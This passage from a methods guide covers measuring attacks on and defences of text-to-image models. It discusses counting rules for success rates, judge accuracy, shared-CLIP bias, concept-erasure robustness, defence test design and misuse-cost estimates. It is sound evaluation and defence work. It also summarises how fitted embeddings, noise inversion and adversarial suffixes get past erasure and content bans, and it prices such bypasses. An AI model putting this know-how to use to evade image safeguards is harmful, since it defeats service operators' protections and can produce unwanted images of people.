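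The paper defines acc-K ambiguously, as "the rate at which the first K adversarial images are correctly classified". This could also mean the average share of images that pass, or the rate at which all K images pass, but the reported results rule out both readings. The average share for ten images would be 25.7%, and requiring every image to pass would give a lower figure for ten images than for five. The reported figure rises from 40.0% for five images to 44.8% for ten.

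A simple model can estimate what the three-of-five rule would have given. It assumes that each pair has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.13 and 0.37, the average rate is about 26%, and the model predicts that at least one of five images succeeds for 40% of pairs and at least one of ten for 45%, almost exactly as reported. Under this model, most pairs have rates near 0, a smaller group has rates near 1, and about 25% of pairs would pass the three-of-five rule. This estimate is probably much closer to the truth than 11%.

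Other results from the same study show how much the concentration varies:

| Test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Single images that passed | At least one of ten passed | The same, if images were independent | Average passes among pairs with any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts, target style | 3.7% | 17.5% | 31% | 2.1 of ten |
| Style attack, five added tokens, object protected | 10.5% | 28.3% | 67% | 3.7 of ten |
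| Object attack, five added tokens | 17.9% | 35.1% | 86% | 5.1 of ten |
| Object attack, words replaced | 25.7% | 44.8% | 95% | 5.7 of ten |

The last column measures reliability. Clean prompts that produced the target style by accident did so in about two of ten images, while successful object attacks usually worked in about half. The one-of-ten rate alone does not show this difference.

The right success rule depends on the claim. An attacker who can look at ten images and keep the best needs only one success, so counting a prompt as successful if at least one of its ten images passes is a fair measure of what that attacker can achieve. If the claim is that an adversarial prompt reliably steers the model, the per-image success rate or a majority rule is more appropriate. Reporting the number of passing images for every prompt lets readers apply any rule.

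### How many images and how many prompts

Because images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, $n$ images carry less information than $n$ independent ones would. With $m$ images per prompt-target pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between images from the same pair, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the beta model above, $\rho$ is about 0.67. The 10,000 images in the object attack are then worth about 1,400 independent images, and the margin of error on the 25.7% is about 2.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. The true margin is wider still, because the 1,000 pairs reuse 100 prompts and ten targets.

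Generating five images for each of 2,000 pairs would also produce 10,000 images, but they would be equivalent to only about 2,700 independent ones. However, each new pair needs its own search.

Generating many images per prompt is useful for studying that prompt alone. Shahgir and colleagues generated 64 images for each caption to measure how reliably the model could draw it. Even with 64 images, a caption that truly works 90% of the time would usually score between about 83% and 97%, so their 90% cutoff must have misclassified some captions.

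### How accurate automatic judges are

People can't label every image in a large test, so most studies use an automatic judge. Shahgir and colleagues checked theirs against human labels. Three volunteers each saw 200 randomly chosen images and could tick the original caption, the target caption, both or neither. The majority vote was taken as the correct label.

The volunteers agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.66 and 0.78 for each pair of volunteers. The automatic judges agreed less well with the majority vote:

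| Judge | Agreement over three classes | Agreement on success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (vision-language model) | 79% | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (vision-language model) | 76% | 83% |
| CLIP | 62% | 70% |
| CLIP-336 (takes larger images) | 60% | 68% |

The three classes were images that matched the target, images that matched the original, and all others. The researchers asked the vision-language models whether an image matched a caption. For the CLIP models, they used the similarity threshold that gave the best agreement. The CLIP models did worst despite this advantage.

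With 200 images, the margin of error on InstructBLIP's 79% agreement is about six points, so it wasn't clearly better than LLaVA-1.5. Agreement can also look high when successes are rare. If a quarter of the images were successes, a judge that always answered "failure" would agree with people 75% of the time, more often than either CLIP model did. A check should therefore also include precision, the share of images the judge passed that people also passed, and recall, the share of true successes that the judge passed.

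Judge errors push low rates up and high rates down. If $r$ is the judge's recall, $f$ is the share of failures that it wrongly passes and $t$ is the true success rate, then

$$\text{reported rate}=r\,t+f\,(1-t)$$

Suppose a judge is right 86% of the time on both successes and failures, so $r=0.86$ and $f=0.14$. An attack that never works would score 14%, one that works 26% of the time would score 33%, and one that works 90% of the time would score 79%. The one-of-ten rule makes false successes more common. With independent errors, even a judge with $f=0.02$ would report a success for 18% of prompts even if the attack never worked.

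Two studies of text judges suggest that these errors are often large. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automatic judges on 596 language-model answers that people had labelled. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. These figures allow a correction:

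$$\text{true rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If half of the attacks truly succeeded, the measured success rate would be 58% with the classifier but 3% with a judge that has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.06.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects success rates by precision alone, which removes false successes but doesn't add back the ones that the judge missed. The paper reports human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also reports that labels became rarer toward the harmful end of the scale, which fits 22%.) On average, the other judges tested on these answers did only slightly better than chance. They would probably do better on an ordinary mix of answers, because the test included only answers that one judge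 had already flagged, which left out easy failures such as plain refusals.

The study attributes the errors to three differences between the data used to validate a judge and the data it later scores: attacks distort the outputs, other models write differently, and some topics are harder to judge. An image judge validated on clean pictures from Stable Diffusion may likewise fail on the distorted pictures that some suffixes produce, or on pictures from FLUX.

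A judge's precision in one test may also not hold in another. A judge with recall $r=0.97$ and false-positive rate $f=0.05$ has a precision of 95% when half of the images are successes, but only 16% when 1% are. A tester should therefore label a random sample of images from the attack under test, including some that the judge rejected, because recall can't be measured without them.

### When the attack and the judge both use CLIP

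Zhang, Wang and Liu used CLIP both to search for prompts and to judge the generated images, so an error in CLIP can bias both steps in the same direction. For example, if CLIP placed any picture with a large orange shape close to "toucan", the search would favour prompts that produce orange shapes, and the evaluation would count the resulting images as toucans.

When the attack's search and the judge both use CLIP, the search may favour images that the judge gets wrong, which inflates the success rate. An independent judge also makes mistakes, but the search doesn't tend to find them. Sharing a model can also distort comparisons with attacks that don't use CLIP, which don't benefit from the judge's errors in this way. The classifier mistook only 0.1% of images from clean prompts for the target object, but clean prompts can't reveal errors that only adversarial prompts trigger.

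The search and the judge partly overlap in this study, because the search scores the prompt, the judge scores the finished image, and the denoiser must still generate an image that passes. The size of the overlap is unknown. The simplest way to measure it is to score the same images again with a judge that doesn't use CLIP, such as an object detector, which MMP-Attack's tests used throughout. A vision-language model may not be fully independent, since LLaVA-1.5, for example, encodes images with CLIP.

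A similar problem arises without CLIP. *A Coin Flip for Safety* separates attacks that use the judge's score to guide their search from attacks that generate many outputs and keep any that the judge passes. Both kinds can fool the judge unintentionally. The study includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly passed one failure in 10,000 and its errors were independent, it would produce a false success for about 63% of requests on which all 10,000 attempts failed.

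### One attack, several judges

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from several judges side by side. Its black-box attack, AdvPIE, rewrites harmless-looking prompts over 20 rounds. The attack succeeds if a text filter accepts the prompt and the judge flags at least one of three images. Three software judges scored the images: Gemma, a Google vision-language model; LLaVA Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe images; and SafeSearch, Google's commercial image filter. Three trained annotators also rated 220 prompt-image pairs for each method and model.

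| Image model | Gemma | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch | At least one person | Most people | All three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 34.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 36.5% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 37.0% | 11.0% | 2.0% |

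By Gemma's ratings, the attack worked almost twice as often on the two models without safety training as on the two with it. The majority of annotators put all four models at about the same level, so the two columns lead to opposite conclusions about whether the safety training protects against the attack.

The counting rule explains only part of the gap between Gemma and the annotators, who rated single images. If Gemma flagged at least one of three images for 58.7% of prompts, it must have flagged at least 19.6% of images, well above the 11.0% that most annotators accepted. The annotators also had to judge that the prompt looked harmless, which lowered their figure. The comparison assumes that the 220 pairs were a fair sample of the attack's output.

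SafeSearch gave such low rates mainly because it checks for a narrow range of content, chiefly adult and violent images. Gemma's judgments cover more, so the difference between the two isn't simply a matter of accuracy.

The annotators also often disagreed. At least one saw a success in 37.0% of the FLUX cases, but all three did in only 2.0%, or about four of the 220. People agreed much more when Shahgir and colleagues asked them whether a picture showed a cabin or a backpack. Broad semantic goals are harder to judge than named objects, so testers need to report how they handled disagreement.

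Gemma also guided AdvPIE's search, so it might have favoured the prompts it had helped to select, but the results on a commercial Stable Diffusion service don't show this. AdvPIE's rate was 50.5% when judged by Gemma and 38.0% when judged by LLaVA Guard, about a quarter lower. The rate for ART, an earlier method that Ma and colleagues ran with its original models, also fell by about a quarter, from 40.1% to 30.1%. This comparison can't detect a bias shared by both software judges, and the human ratings suggest there may be one.

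AdvPIE's results on the same service also varied widely by category:

| Category | Gemma | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.0% | 66.0% | 0.3% |
| Harassment | 64.0% | 43.0% | 0.6% |
| Spam | 58.2% | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Self-harm | 57.1% | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| Deception | 56.0% | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Illegal activity | 54.6% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Violence | 48.0% | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Political content | 47.5% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
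| Shocking content | 46.1% | 30.5% | 2.8% |
| Public health | 31.0% | 35.0% | 3.2% |
| Sexual content | 15.5% | 12.5% | 1.7% |

The ranking of the categories depends on the judge. Political content ranks eighth of eleven with Gemma as the judge and second with LLaVA Guard, while self-harm falls from fourth to tenth. The overall average of 50.5% weights each category equally, so a different mix of categories would change it even if the results within each category stayed the same.

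Some of these rates may include harmless pictures counted as successes. The study's definition of political content covers elections and voting, and one of its starting prompts describes people queuing at a small-town polling station. A judge that applied the definition literally could flag a faithful picture of that scene. The main results don't include a success rate for the unaltered starting prompts, so it is unclear how much the attack added in each category.

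### Strict tests and what was preserved

As with the style attack, separate rates for each condition don't show how often one image meets them all. Suppose an entity swap produces the bird in 70% of images, removes the car from 80% and keeps the beach in 60%. The share that meets all three conditions could be from 10% to 60%.

The separate answers are still useful because they show why an attack failed. Shahgir and colleagues gave their volunteers two checkboxes, which made it possible to distinguish an image with both objects from one with neither. A single "success" button would have merged these two cases.

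Zhang, Wang and Liu's preservation measure, semantic consistency, covers only the original object. A tester can check the rest of the scene by asking about each remaining element of the clean prompt.

That study also reports FID, the distance between two sets of images, which could be mistaken for a preservation score. FID fell from 96.7 with ATM's word replacements to 81.4 with the researchers' own. The researchers measured it against reference pictures of the target, so a lower FID means that the images looked more like the target, but it doesn't show whether they still included the beach.

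Adding conditions to the definition of a successful attack usually lowers the success rate. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that also requiring the image to match the intended meaning reduced the rate from 80.00% to 74.74% in one test and from 55.79% to 47.37% in another. Reporting both rates shows how many successes depend on the looser definition.

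A tester should also apply the strict test to the clean prompt, which gives a floor for the attack's success rate, and to the plain target caption, which gives a realistic ceiling.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate estimates its own probability well. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be unfair no matter how many patients took part.

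Comparing a one-of-ten rate with a per-image rate is the same mistake, as is comparing rates from different sets of prompts. A set of short prompts such as "a photo of car" represents a different population of requests than a set of full sentences. The underlying probability depends on the success criterion, the mix of goals, the attacker's access and resources, and how attempts are combined into one result. RIATIG's results fell sharply when Zhang, Wang and Liu changed several of these at once.

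Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the success criterion from the judge. The criterion is what the tester means by success, and the judge is an imperfect way of applying it. A criterion can be precise and still useless, as in their example of defining undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". Counting any drop in CLIP score as the removal of a car from an image would be a milder version of this mistake.

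Settings that leave the average success rate unchanged can still affect the comparison. One experiment with 100 prompts varied a language model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts changed a lot.

Two image models can have the same per-image success rate but differ in how many prompts succeed at least once over several images. For example, if a quarter of adversarial prompts always work on one model and the rest never do, while every prompt works a quarter of the time on the other, both have a per-image rate of 25%. With ten images per prompt, at least one would succeed for 25% of prompts on the first model and about 94% on the second. The guidance scale could cause such a difference because it changes how much images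 from the same prompt vary. A tester comparing two models should report both the per-image rates and the number of successful images for each prompt.

The safest way to compare two attacks is to run them on the same model, prompts and targets, with the same seeds, judge and number of attempts. Confidence intervals then show whether the difference could be due to chance, but they can't correct for a biased judge or for two tests that measure different things.

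### Checklist for reading a reported rate

- Identify what the rate counts: images, prompts, suffixes, or pairs of prompt and target.
- If the rule is "at least one of $N$", divide the rate by $N$ to find the lowest per-image rate it allows. A rate of 44.8% for one of ten could mean that as few as 4.5% of images passed.
- Look for the base rate under the same rule. If the report gives only a per-image base rate, multiply it by $N$ to get the highest value that the one-of-$N$ base rate could have.
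- Check whether people labelled a sample of the adversarial images, and compare the success rate with the judge's false-positive rate. A success rate that is no higher could come entirely from judge errors.
- Find out whether the judge, or a model with the same image encoder, also guided the search.
- Check that the rate comes from new images with fixed seeds, not from the images that the search used to select its prompts.
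- Look for the share of images that met every condition at once, including the parts of the scene that should have stayed the same.
- Judge the sample size by the number of different prompts and targets, not by the number of images.
- Before comparing two rates, check that the models, guidance scales, prompts, targets and numbers of attempts match.

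## Testing defences

A defence has a different job for each kind of attack. Against an untargeted attack, it must keep the picture true to the clean prompt despite the altered text. Against an attack with a semantic goal, such as producing a banned theme, it must block every picture in that broad category. Against an attack with a specific target, such as replacing a car with a bird, it must detect the replacement even though a picture of a bird is harmless. This last job is the hardest, because the defence normally has access only to the adversarial prompt. If the prompt contains both "car" and words that suggest a bird, the defence has to determine which one the user wanted.

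| Defence | Where it acts | Goals it can address | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | The text or its embedding | Banned objects and themes, and gibberish suffixes with any goal | Fluent text about ordinary things |
| Image check | The finished picture | Any category a classifier can recognise | A harmless swap, unless the check knows the intended scene |
| Concept removal | The weights | One named object, style or theme | Targets that nobody listed |
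| Guided avoidance | Each denoising step | One named object, style or theme | Targets that nobody listed |
| Encoder hardening | The text encoder | Untargeted attacks that make small edits | Targets named in ordinary words |

### Checking the prompt

The simplest prompt check is a list of banned words. Latent Guard, one of the defences in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, compares meanings instead. It adds a small trained layer $g$ on top of CLIP's text encoder $F_T$ and blocks a prompt $x$ if it lies too close to any banned concept $c_k$:

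$$\min_k\; d\left(g(F_T(x)),\,g(F_T(c_k))\right)<\theta$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $\theta$ is a threshold. This check is well suited to detecting attacks that move a prompt's embedding toward a target, because it measures much the same thing. GuardT2I, another defence in the survey, turns the prompt into ordinary language and then applies a word list and a classifier. Both look for prohibited content, so neither would flag an attack with a harmless target, such as a bird.

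A check for unnatural text doesn't need to know the attack's target, but it can flag ordinary users' prompts by mistake. In *Erased but Exploitable* (2026), a gibberish detector flagged all the prompts from one older attack, but only 26% and 33% of the prompts from two versions of a fluent attack. It flagged a larger share, 51%, of the prompts in I2P, a collection of prompts that real users wrote for an image generator. People often write such prompts as lists of keywords, which probably explains the false alarms. I2P contains only prompts linked to inappropriate content, so the rate may differ for other users.

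The choice of attack can also change how good a check looks. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) compares six earlier attacks with a new one that writes fluent prompts, all aimed at unsafe content:

| Prompt check | Best result of the six earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 34.6% | 81.0% |
| Prompt classifier | 43.1% | 63.2% |
| GuardT2I | 25.7% | 32.5% |

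A tester who used only the earlier attacks would have rated the word list above the classifier. GuardT2I did best in both columns, but these rates don't measure how many ordinary prompts each check refused.

### Checking the finished picture

An image check can catch a prohibited picture however the attacker obtained it, because it doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. Its weakness is the threshold, since a setting that catches more adversarial images also blocks more clean ones. *SC-Pro* (2025) strengthens existing safety checkers by running 16 probes on each image, but still faces this trade-off. Its experiments used sets of 200 samples, and even a check with no false alarms in 200 clean images could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

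The check would have to compare the picture with the prompt to catch an attack that turns a car into a bird, for example by asking an object detector whether there is a car. This would work against some suffix attacks, since the word "car" is still in the text. But generators also leave objects out by accident. On ordinary prompts that name four objects, the check would flag about 56% of FLUX.1 dev's images. When an image is flagged, generating it again would be more sensible than refusing the request.

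### Removing a concept from the weights

Concept removal, or concept erasure, edits the model so that it no longer draws something. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to do this. ESD fine-tunes the denoiser so that its prediction for the unwanted concept $c$ moves toward

$$\epsilon_0(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_0(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_0(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the original denoiser and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is classifier-free guidance in reverse, so a prompt for a car steers the picture away from cars. UCE changes the cross-attention matrices so that the unwanted word produces the keys and values of a harmless substitute, while other words keep theirs. The semantic backdoor by Chen, Jiang and colleagues used nearly the same mathematics to insert a scene. A third method, Receler, also searches for adversarial prompts during training and teaches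 the model to resist them.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested all three on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten harmless targets, including airplanes, birds and trucks. They generated 150 plain-prompt images per target and used an object detector to find the removed object. They also tried inputs other than text. One was an embedding fitted to example pictures, and another was starting noise computed from a picture of the object. The table shows how often the object appeared:

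| Input | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding fitted on the unedited model | | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding fitted on the edited model | | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise computed with the edited model, empty prompt | | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Weng and colleagues used the same adversarial prompts on every model, so the attack didn't adapt to the defence. Receler's result looks excellent in that test, but when the embedding was fitted to Receler's own weights, the object returned in 56.0% of images.

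The averages also hide large differences between targets. With plain prompts, Receler still left a car in 50.7% of images but a dog in only 2.0%. Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are harder to remove because they vary so much in appearance.

The last row needs a control because noise computed from a picture retains much of that picture. The model may be reconstructing the airplane from the input rather than from what it learned in training. A tester could repeat the procedure with an object that the unedited model never learned. If that object also reappears, the test provides little evidence about whether removal worked.

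Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a defence for this case. It uses attention maps to find where the removed object is forming, replaces that part of the latent with random noise at one step, and then continues denoising. With IRECE, the object appeared in 35.1% of images for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Tests should also include images without the object, to measure how often the defence damages them.

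Removing a concept more strongly can damage a model's other abilities. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) introduces HiRM and tests its removal of objects and styles. One test gives the edited model a half-finished picture from the original model to complete, and the other adds noise to the latent partway through. The removed concept was recognisable in 9.4% of HiRM's images in the first test and 7.0% in the second, compared with up to 42.7% for UCE. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1% for HiRM and about 52% for GA and STEREO, two other robust methods.

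*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a method called SPM kept its pictures close to their prompts but let through many more unsafe images than the paper's own method. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that many removal methods still leave traces in the model of the concept they are meant to remove.

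Some methods edit only the text encoder. *TEA* (2026) trains the encoder against a second network, called a discriminator, using a small set of prompt pairs. Training takes seconds and needs no adversarial prompts, whereas some earlier methods needed large datasets or a compute-intensive search for attacks.

### Steering away from a concept

Guided avoidance changes each denoising step without changing the model's weights. In its simplest form, a negative prompt replaces the empty caption in classifier-free guidance. If the prompt is "a busy street" and the negative prompt is "car", guidance pushes the picture away from cars. This works for any object, style or theme that the model can generate by name, but the defender has to choose it in advance. They can't list every harmless thing an attack might substitute for a car, and using "bird" as a negative prompt would also spoil requests for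 birds.

*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that combining avoidance with concept removal often added little protection or even reduced it. This is probably because removal changes what the model does with the concept's name. If "car" no longer leads the model toward cars, steering away from "car" no longer avoids them. Replacing the negative prompt with an embedding that still evoked the removed concept consistently improved protection against nudity and violence. Testers should therefore test combined defences together, because results for each defence alone don't predict how well they work in combination.

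*DiSCO* (2026) appends a suffix to the user's prompt to steer the output away from unsafe content, without rewriting the request itself. In effect, it uses an adversarial suffix as a defence. On FLUX, it reduced one attack's success rate from 38.3% to 15.2%, or from about 31 of 81 prompts to 12. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced another attack's success rate from 76.7% to 50.6%. The paper reports an overall safety gain of 37.3% and a fidelity loss of 4.7%.

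### Training the text encoder to resist changes

Encoder hardening addresses untargeted attacks on ordinary content. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call their method LEAF. It trains a new encoder $F_\theta$ to give an altered prompt the embedding that the old encoder $F_{\text{old}}$ gave the clean one:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{x_i'}\left\|F_{\text{old}}(x_i)-F_\theta(x_i')\right\|_2^2$$

Here $x_i'$ is any version of prompt $x_i$ with one character changed. Finding the exact worst change would take too long, so for each caption the training tries 50 random positions, picks the most damaging, and then tries 50 random characters there. The method is nearly the reverse of the text-encoder backdoor, which gives an altered prompt the embedding of the attacker's target.

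They attacked the original and hardened encoders separately, so the search could adapt to the defence. The table shows the average CLIP score between each picture and its unaltered caption:

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, hardened | SDXL, original | SDXL, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
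| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

Changing two characters in a prompt could make the original SD 1.5 draw a footballer instead of a grizzly bear. The hardened version followed its captions more closely, but hardening recovered only about a quarter of the score lost to two character changes on SD 1.5, and a third on SDXL. The embeddings improved much more. On SD 1.5, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and altered prompts rose from 0.33 to 0.73, so a tester who measured only embeddings would have greatly overstated the protection.

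Hardening lowered scores on ordinary prompts by only 0.5 points on SD 1.5 and 0.1 on SDXL. The size of the drop depends on how the training treats real words. LEAF doesn't train on edits that turn one English word into another. An encoder that learns to treat "cat" as a misspelling of "car" gets worse at telling them apart. In an image classification test without this rule, hardening reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%.

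### Has the gap closed?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found no defence against stray characters and typos in ordinary prompts, and Shahgir and colleagues knew of none against attacks unrelated to unsafe images. The gap has since partly closed for untargeted attacks. LEAF covers small character edits, and *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) aims to make SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 robust to misspelled prompts such as "An image of dg in blak".

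Defending against attacks with specific harmless targets still appears to be an open problem. The LEAF paper did not study attacks that replace or insert whole tokens, because such changes often alter the meaning of the sentence. A suffix like "tongue pied chihuahua terrier" poses this difficulty, since the encoder would have to ignore real words that another user might want. No published defence seems to report how often it stops a suffix from turning a car into a bird.

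Most recent work still focuses on unsafe content. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) uses the term "targeted attacks" only for those that produce unauthorised or harmful images. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) removes protected characters, and a detector then found them in only 10% of images. However, it tests adversarial prompts only for nudity, partly because some existing attacks provide prompts only for that. A low attack success rate on unsafe content isn't evidence that the defence would protect ordinary objects or styles.

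### Designing a sound test

The attacker in the test should know the defence and run a new search against it. Reusing old adversarial prompts makes almost any change to the model look protective. The suffixes of Shahgir and colleagues failed to transfer even between two undefended versions of Stable Diffusion, and old prompts could also fail on a fine-tuned encoder that is no harder to attack. Some papers do test against attackers who adapt, including *AEIOU* (2024) for its prompt check. If the search fails, the report should give the search budget.

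For a defence against swapping a car for a bird, the test needs ordinary prompts as well as the attack:

| Prompt | What a good defence allows |
|---|---|
| "A photo of a car on a beach" with an adversarial suffix | A car on a beach |
| "A photo of a car on a beach" | Much the same picture as without the defence |
| "A photo of a cra on a beach" | A car on a beach |
| "A photo of a bird on a beach" | A bird on a beach |
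| "A photo of a bird on a car" | Both objects |

A defence that refused every mention of birds would stop the attack but fail the last two rows. One that ignored everything after "beach" would pass the whole table, so the test set should also include long, detailed prompts whose last words matter. The tester should also run every prompt on the same seeds without the defence, to confirm that the attack works and to identify mistakes that the defence didn't cause.

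Repeated attempts need their own figure, especially for defences with random steps, because an attacker can simply resubmit a prompt.

A defence can refuse legitimate users' prompts, worsen their pictures and slow the service. *Patronus* (2025) uses a reasonable set of measures, including the shares of adversarial and ordinary prompts that the defence flags, the CLIP score, FID and LPIPS. LPIPS estimates how different two images look, so comparing pictures made from the same ordinary prompt and seed, with and without the defence, shows how much the defence changes ordinary output.

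Zhang and colleagues describe FPR@TPR95, a measure for checks with an adjustable threshold. It is the share of ordinary prompts that a check flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of prohibited ones. If that share is 5% and a service receives 1,000 attacks among a million ordinary prompts, the check would stop 950 attacks and refuse 50,000 legitimate requests, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. The tester should set the threshold on separate prompts before the final test, because choosing it afterwards makes both rates look better than they will be in use.

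## Judging misuse risk

An attack's success rate measures how often it steers a model. Whether it causes harm depends on whether it gives someone a picture they couldn't have had more easily another way. A suffix that turned cars into dogs 90% of the time wouldn't help a user of an unfiltered model who wants a picture of a dog, because that user could type "dog".

### Who gains from steering

Steering helps someone only when a plain request wouldn't work. A plain request can fail because a safeguard refuses it, because the person wants to change what somebody else's prompt or model produces, or because they have to hide what they are asking for.

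*A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) lists adversarial, jailbreak and backdoor attacks on image generators as separate threats. This distinction helps identify the victim, because a jailbreaker wants the image the attack produces, while the user of a backdoored model doesn't.

| Situation | What steering adds | What a tester should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model, user's own prompt | Nothing | Nothing, as far as misuse is concerned |
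| A safeguard blocks the plain request | A picture the service would refuse | Success against the whole service, compared with a plain request |
| A third party alters a prompt or model | A picture the user didn't ask for | How often ordinary users get it |
| The user has to hide the intent | A prompt that looks harmless | How often a reader or prompt check recognises the request |

Some published rates for unsafe content fall between the first two rows. For example, the text filter in the tests by Ma and colleagues isn't part of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large or FLUX.1 schnell, so anyone who downloads these models can run them without it and prompt directly for unsafe content. The rates are evidence that harmless-looking text can lead to harmful pictures, which matters to ordinary users who might get them by accident. They are much weaker evidence of what an attacker gains.

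### What one usable picture costs

Marginal risk is the harm that an attack adds to what people could already do. One way to estimate it is to compare the cost of a usable picture with and without the attack. With the attack, the cost is roughly

$$C=\frac{c_{\text{search}}}{m}+\frac{c}{p\,(1-r)}$$

where $c_{\text{search}}$ is the cost of finding the adversarial prompt, $m$ is the number of usable pictures the attacker makes with it, $c$ is the price of generating one image, $p$ is the share of images that meet the attacker's needs, and $r$ is the share of those that an output check blocks.

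The first term matters most to someone who needs a single picture. The 10,000-query black-box search described earlier would cost $400 at an assumed price of 4 cents an image. Someone who needs one picture would pay the full $400 for it, while spreading the search over 10,000 pictures would add only 4 cents to each.

### One exact image, needed once

Imagine a service that refuses to draw birds. A user wants one convincing photo of a gull on a red car, on a beach that looks like a particular one. The five-token suffixes of Zhang, Wang and Liu produced the target object in 17.9% of images. Suppose that the car and the beach survive in half of those images, that the gull has the right pose in a fifth of what remains, and that a quarter of the rest have no visible flaw. The share of usable images is then

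$$0.179\times0.5\times0.2\times0.25\approx0.0045$$

or about one in 223. The user would need about 670 images for a 95% chance of getting one. That would cost about $27 and take an hour of sorting at five seconds an image, so neither money nor time offers much protection.

A patient attacker can do better, because the successes were concentrated in about a third of the prompt-target pairs. In those pairs, about half of the images showed the target. If a new search for the same pair is equally likely to work, the attacker can drop any suffix that fails ten times and search again. Finding a good suffix then takes about 28 images, and using it takes about 78 more.

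The alternatives are still easier. The last two rows below assume that an unfiltered model draws the gull in 90% of images when someone asks for it, and that an editing tool does not change the rest of the photo.

| Route | Usable images | Images needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix, no screening | 0.45% | 223 |
| Suffix, weak ones dropped after ten images | 1.3% once a good one turns up | 107 |
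| Plain prompt on an unfiltered model | 2.3% | 44 |
| Editing a real photo of the car and beach | 4.5% | 22 |

Editing a photo works better than using an adversarial suffix because the photo already contains most of the details that must be exact. The advantage is larger when the picture must show a private individual, because an editing tool can start from a photo of that person, while no suffix can make a model draw a face that was not in its training data.

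Repeated attempts give the service a chance to notice misuse. If it flags 5% of unsuccessful attempts and closes an account at the third flag, a user without screening has about a 23% chance of getting the picture before the account is closed. Testers should therefore include account rules, because a success rate measured on the model alone doesn't reflect them.

### Any image of a theme, needed in bulk

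The next example is a service that bans watercolours and someone who wants 10,000 of them on any subject. The table uses the style rates that Zhang, Wang and Liu measured for clean prompts and for suffixes that don't protect the original object. The assumptions are again a price of 4 cents an image and a 90% success rate for plain requests on an unfiltered model.

| Route | Images that reach the user as watercolours | Images needed for 10,000 | Cost |
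|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts, no output check | 3.7% | 270,000 | $10,800 |
| Suffix, no output check | 39.3% | 25,400 | $1,020 |
| Suffix, output check that catches 95% | 2.0% | 509,000 | $20,400 |
| Plain prompt on an unfiltered model | 90% | 11,100 | $440 |

If nobody checks the generated images, an attack with the suffix costs a tenth as much as relying on the model to produce the image by accident. With a good output check, the attack costs about 46 times as much as using another model.

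The output check also reveals the attacker. For each watercolour that gets through, it blocks 19. If the service closes an account at the third block, an account yields on average

$$3\times\frac{1-r}{r}=3\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx0.16$$

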